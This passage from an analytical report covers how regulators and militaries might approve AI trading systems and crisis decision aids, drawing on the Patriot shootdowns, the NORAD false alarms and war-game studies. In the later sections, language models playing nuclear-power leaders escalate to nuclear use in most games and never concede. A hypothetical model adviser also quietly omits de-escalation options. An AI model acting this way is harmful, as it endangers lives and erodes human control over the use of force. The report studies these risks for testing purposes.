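Another argument is that varied models will steady the market because they won't all sell at once, and the fund experiment gives this some support. If θ is 0.6 and the language models' disagreement leads 15 of the other investors to withdraw, staying still pays 1.07, so leaving isn't worthwhile and the run won't necessarily spread. If 25 withdraw, staying pays only 0.90. Disagreement helps only while enough investors stay, which nobody can be sure of in advance. Kohli's results suggest that an approver should look for variety in the rules that trigger sales, since different models connected to the same risk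 rule will still sell together.

The everyday benefits of these systems are a good reason not to ban them, but they don't make up for a failure in a crisis if the programs that provide liquidity stop trading when others need it most.

### Evidence for three levels of use

The more an AI system can do without a person, the more an approver should know about the systems around it. A system's level of autonomy depends on how people actually use it. If a client approves every recommendation within two seconds, the system has effectively moved from the first row of this table to the second.

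| Level of use | Joint evidence to require | Reason to refuse or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice:** a person decides on and places each order | An estimate of how many people use the same model or data. A test that gives the model the same bad news on behalf of many different clients and counts how many it tells to sell. Drills showing how often people reject wrong advice | Most clients get the same instruction to sell, and few question it |
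| **Execution within limits:** the AI places orders under rules that a person has set | The total sales if every firm reaches its limit at once. The loop gain with other firms' risk rules when buyers are scarce. A joint test of the stops, including unfinished hedges | The gain could approach one, or many systems have the same trigger and sell immediately |
| **Autonomous trading:** the AI chooses its own strategy | Everything in the row above. Long simulations with other learning programs and trend-followers, repeated after each update, to look for runs, collusion and bubbles. Live data on the agents' total trading, and a tested way to slow it | Nobody can observe the agents' total trading, or the programs behave safely only when tested alone |

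## Deciding on AI decision aids in military crises

Whoever approves a military decision aid can't ask the other side how its systems work, whereas a financial regulator can ask every firm in a market for data. There is little public evidence of how AI advice affects a real crisis. Two older cases are useful because there are official records of automated systems giving wrong answers to people who had very little time.

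### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects and can engage targets largely automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none did any damage.

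The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to base when a battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Both crew members died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had identified both aircraft as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

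Several weaknesses combined in the loss of the Tornado. The computer used broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, as the government acknowledged (Hansard, 2004), so an aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) device, a transponder that marks an aircraft as friendly, had probably lost power, but FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed normal to the crew. FlightGlobal also reports that the battery was operating on its own, without other units that might have told it the aircraft was friendly. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems in general lacked the links to share such information.

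The crew's procedures didn't make up for these gaps. Patriot batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the findings, said the battery had followed those rules. The Defense Science Board adds that crews had learned to trust the software. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had faded.

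The wide criteria depended on an unstated assumption that friendly aircraft would identify themselves or that someone else would identify them. Neither happened that night. Testing the Patriot against incoming missiles would not have revealed this problem, nor would testing the Tornado's device on the ground before it lost power.

The two governments emphasised different causes, and each had a reason to blame the other's equipment. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report says US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty device and said the battery's crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* says the British inquiry also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and the battery's isolation. The British list is more useful to someone deciding whether to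 approve a decision aid, because such devices will sometimes fail and the other systems and people involved have to cope when they do.

Less is public about the F/A-18 incident. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to it, but the Defense Science Board warns that the data on these incidents are often not enough to determine the exact causes.

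### Why trusting the software made sense in another war

The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot's automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. Iraq fired few missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If one friendly flight in 1,000 had looked like a missile to some battery, there would have been 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about four alarms in five would have been false. If Iraq had fired 400 missiles, fewer than one alarm in ten would have been false. The same software would therefore deserve a crew's trust in a heavy missile attack, but not when missiles are few and friendly flights are many.

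The number of encounters also matters. The Board estimates that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, a system that wrongly fires once in a million would shoot down two aircraft on average, the number actually lost. Testers would need millions of test runs without an error to show that its error rate was that low.

In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. No one died, but the case shows how two self-defence rules can trigger each other. A battery's crew targets an aircraft because they fear an attack on their radar, and the pilot responds by attacking the radar.

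The Board recommended fixing the IFF system, setting up safe return routes for aircraft and giving operators more control. It also expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave operators less time for each decision. An approver should therefore test the crew under those conditions before assuming that more human control will help.

### Two false attacks on the United States

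In the late 1970s, the United States used satellites to watch for the heat of Soviet missile launches and radars to track the missiles in flight. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the US Congress's auditing agency, the GAO. All four command posts saw what looked like a massive attack (Wright, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, 2015). Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. NORAD's commander later wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce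 the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

The satellites and radars showed no attack, which seems to have ended the alarm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD recognised and corrected the error in three minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more alarming account from the memoir of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. In it, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the aide told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and other accounts date the call differently.

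The alarms of the following June had another cause. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the events of 3 June to President Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

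| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 |
| 32 | Officers end their emergency conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so the people responsible for assessing the warning couldn't see what their system was displaying to everyone else.

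### What stopped the alarms

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warnings in June 1980: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The officers also had practice, having held 78 conferences in 1979 on possible threats to North America and another 1,544 for routine reasons.

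In the false alarm of November 1979, the simulated attack was realistic by design and appeared at every post, so only the sensors could contradict it. A language model's errors are likely to resemble that simulation more than the random 2s displayed in the June 1980 false alarm, because the model can turn a false claim into a coherent report and send the same report to everyone. An AI aid that merges satellite data, radar data and intelligence into one assessment could also hide the kind of disagreement that exposed both false alarms.

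The officers' procedures also created a problem on 3 June. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference automatically led the Pacific Command to prepare its flying command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. An observer outside the United States would have seen another sign of preparation for war.

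After 3 June, NORAD added a software check, which failed to identify the error when it recurred three days later. More effective changes followed. NORAD got a screen showing what it was sending, stopped using attack messages to test the lines, and built a separate centre for testing software. In most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

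GAO writes that these alarms nearly caused an international crisis, while Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Their case is stronger on the risk of a launch, because many more steps lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. But the alarms came at fairly calm times. As the National Security Archive notes, Sagan argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations had been tense or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

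They also recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding. William Odom, a White House staff officer, had gone further in a 1979 memo (National Security Archive, 2019). He argued against launching missiles on electronic warning alone, because the warning systems weren't good enough and the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The safeguards that worked in 1979 and 1980 all needed time, which a policy of launching quickly would have removed.

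### The flash-war argument

In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could appear on Soviet screens, trigger a Soviet alert and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has since called the automated form of this danger a "flash war", after the stock-market flash crash. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer make a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

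The argument starts from two opposing forces whose systems react to each other within seconds. Each system may have passed its own tests, but neither side can test its system against the other's because both are secret. If the two systems escalate together, commanders may not understand why until the damage is done. The two alert systems in the earlier example reached the top of their scale in eight moves, which would take 80 seconds at ten seconds a move. No authority can pause both sides of a military confrontation the way an exchange could pause the futures market for everyone in 2010.

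There is good reason to doubt that a flash war would run straight from a first incident to a nuclear launch, because wars move more slowly than software. Ships take hours to arrive, an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and a commander can insist on approving each attack. This is less reassuring about cyberattacks, air defences or drones operating close together, where one side's system can do harm before a person on the other side has read the first alarm.

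Human approval slows a feedback loop only if people stop to think. People who follow a checklist can respond quickly too. SAC's crews were starting their engines within about two minutes of the false display because their rules required it even when the data were ambiguous.

No flash war has happened, so the argument rests on analogy and on known feedback loops. It doesn't show how likely such a war is, but it does show that the approver can test a system against many simulated rivals, including faulty and very aggressive ones, and still not know which of them resembles the real one. More testing by one side can't close that gap. This makes a fixed cap on the approver's own system more valuable, because the cap applies whatever the rival does.

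### More room for error

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, and doesn't by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. In its view, escalation depends on the damage on the ground. At one of its workshops, participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by swarms of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and regarded a nuclear response as politically unacceptable.

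The Council thinks that AI's speed and opacity increase the risk of misperception and miscalculation. It also warns that accidents in complex AI systems could be hard to tell apart from enemy interference. In a crisis, a state could therefore retaliate over an internal fault. If a drone control system fails an hour after a rival's threat, its owner may assume an attack, and the rival has no easy way to prove otherwise.

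The Patriot and NORAD cases support the claim that these kinds of failure are old, but not the conclusion that old controls will be enough. A bad track on one radar reaches one battery, whereas an AI model that serves many headquarters can give them all the same wrong assessment. The Council considers people the most vulnerable part of these systems, partly because they may lose skills as they delegate more tasks, as the Patriot officers did.

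### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested whether language models escalate conflicts when they control imaginary countries. In each simulation, copies of the same model controlled all eight countries. All five models they tested showed some escalation, and it was hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old.

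In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) ran longer games between different models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear power. Each pair played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models did the following without seeing the other's choice:

1. They assessed the situation and the opponent.
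2. They predicted the opponent's next action.
3. They announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different.

The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action for analysis but showed the models only descriptions. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Each turn also carried a small chance that an accident would replace a model's choice with a more extreme action. The opponent saw that action but didn't know it was accidental.

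At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. This fell to 18 per cent once a model had used nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

For an approver, the most useful result is how much a model's games depended on its opponent. These are three games in one scenario, a test of an alliance's credibility:

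| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2** | 125 | 40 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 and Claude** | 575 | 19 turns |
| **Claude and Gemini** | 850 | 16 turns |

A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 was still restrained, never going above 250 in this scenario, but Claude took advantage of that restraint and escalated. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. The calm between two copies of GPT-5.2 therefore depended on the pairing, and it doesn't show that restraint by one side keeps a crisis under control.

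### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's median peak level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack.

Payne sensibly concludes that a safety test should vary the time pressure. But these numbers are weaker evidence than they appear that deadlines caused the change, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A better test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

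All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lower levels, 950 and 725, and an accident raised the action to 1,000, the level for all-out war. GPT-5.2 described its choice of 725 as controlled strikes on military targets. Its choices made it easier for an accident to cause all-out war than it would have been from a calm position. An approver who tests an adviser only on the actions it recommends would miss this danger, because the safety of a recommendation also depends on how much could go wrong while people carry it out.

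### Would a model give the same advice in a real crisis?

These games are weak evidence of what a model would advise. The models were playing leaders, some of whom were described in the instructions as inclined to take risks. The games had winners, and in one scenario a model read that its opportunity might not come again. A staff officer who asks for an assessment is setting a different task and may get more cautious answers. Three models and 21 games are also a small sample, and Claude Sonnet 4 is much older than the Anthropic models in the joint tests described earlier.

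Payne had no human players to compare with the models. A 2024 study that Payne cites, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. This makes it harder to dismiss the escalation as what any player would do, although the models in that study are even older than Payne's.

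History can't settle the question either. Leaders have avoided nuclear war for 80 years, but Payne points out that there have been few serious nuclear crises, so luck may be part of the reason.

Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and values the games mainly as a research tool. Some of the results could still matter when a model only advises. Suppose an official asks a model for three options, and it proposes a naval blockade, a cyberattack and a limited strike. The official picks the mildest and feels in control, but the model has already left out a concession or a pause. If officials on the other side get a similar list, each government can keep choosing the mildest option and still escalate at every step. Neither government would notice this by checking whether a person had made the final choice.

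An approver can have testers give the aid the same crisis many times, changing only the deadline, the opponent or the wording of the request, and count how often its list of options includes a way to step back. They should repeat this with experienced officers, some using the aid and others working without it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) usefully covers arms control as well as escalation, because a model that never concedes in a war game might still recommend mutual limits.

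### What the rules cover

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes rapid adoption a priority, including AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons be tested realistically and that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. But the directive applies to weapon systems, which don't include a chatbot that summarises intelligence, even if its summary leads a commander to send a boarding team towards a Chinese ship.

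Realistic testing of a weapon can also leave out the systems around it. The Patriot would have needed tests that combined friendly aircraft, failed IFF devices and missing communications. An approver who relies on the directive should ask which other systems were running during the tests and whether any were degraded.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out the most direct danger, a machine that launches on its own, but doesn't cover the information people use to decide. People were in control throughout the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and their control was useful because they could compare the warning with sensor data. Petrov, too, had to judge a computer's alarm. A president who sees only an AI system's conclusion would still formally make the decision, but couldn't make that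 comparison.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which could partly make up for the lack of a shared authority. In Payne's games, a model that suffered an accident had information its opponent lacked, and a government in that position could use the channel to explain. The rival might not believe it, particularly if the accident had brought a military advantage. A call that takes an hour to arrange can't interrupt an 80-second exchange between automated systems, but it might prevent the retaliation that follows. The two governments would need to practise using the channel, with duty officers who have authority to speak before their leaders are awake.

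### Evidence for three military uses

The approver is freest to refuse an aid in peacetime, before units depend on it. The table applies the earlier steps to three uses. In each case, the tests should involve the people who will use the aid and give them only as much time as they would have in a crisis.

| Use | Joint evidence to require | When to refuse or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence summaries** | Drills in which one false claim reaches several headquarters by different routes, to see whether staff mistake the copies for confirmation. Proof that the source of each claim stays attached when people or software rewrite it | Commanders would have to act before anyone could check the original intelligence, or the aid hides disagreements between sources |
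| **Targeting advice** | Trials with friendly forces present in realistic numbers, and with failed identification devices and lost communications. The share of wrong recommendations that crews reject in the time available. Simulations against several kinds of opposing system, with and without deadlines | Crews have no independent way to identify a target, or most alarms in the expected conditions would be false and the default is to fire |
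| **Missile warning** | Tests with a realistic false attack that reaches every command post. At least two kinds of sensor whose data reach officers without passing through the same AI model. A check that one post's alert, or an attempt to end it, doesn't set off others | The AI's assessment is the only link between the sensors and the person who decides, or a warning can lead to an irreversible action without separate confirmation |
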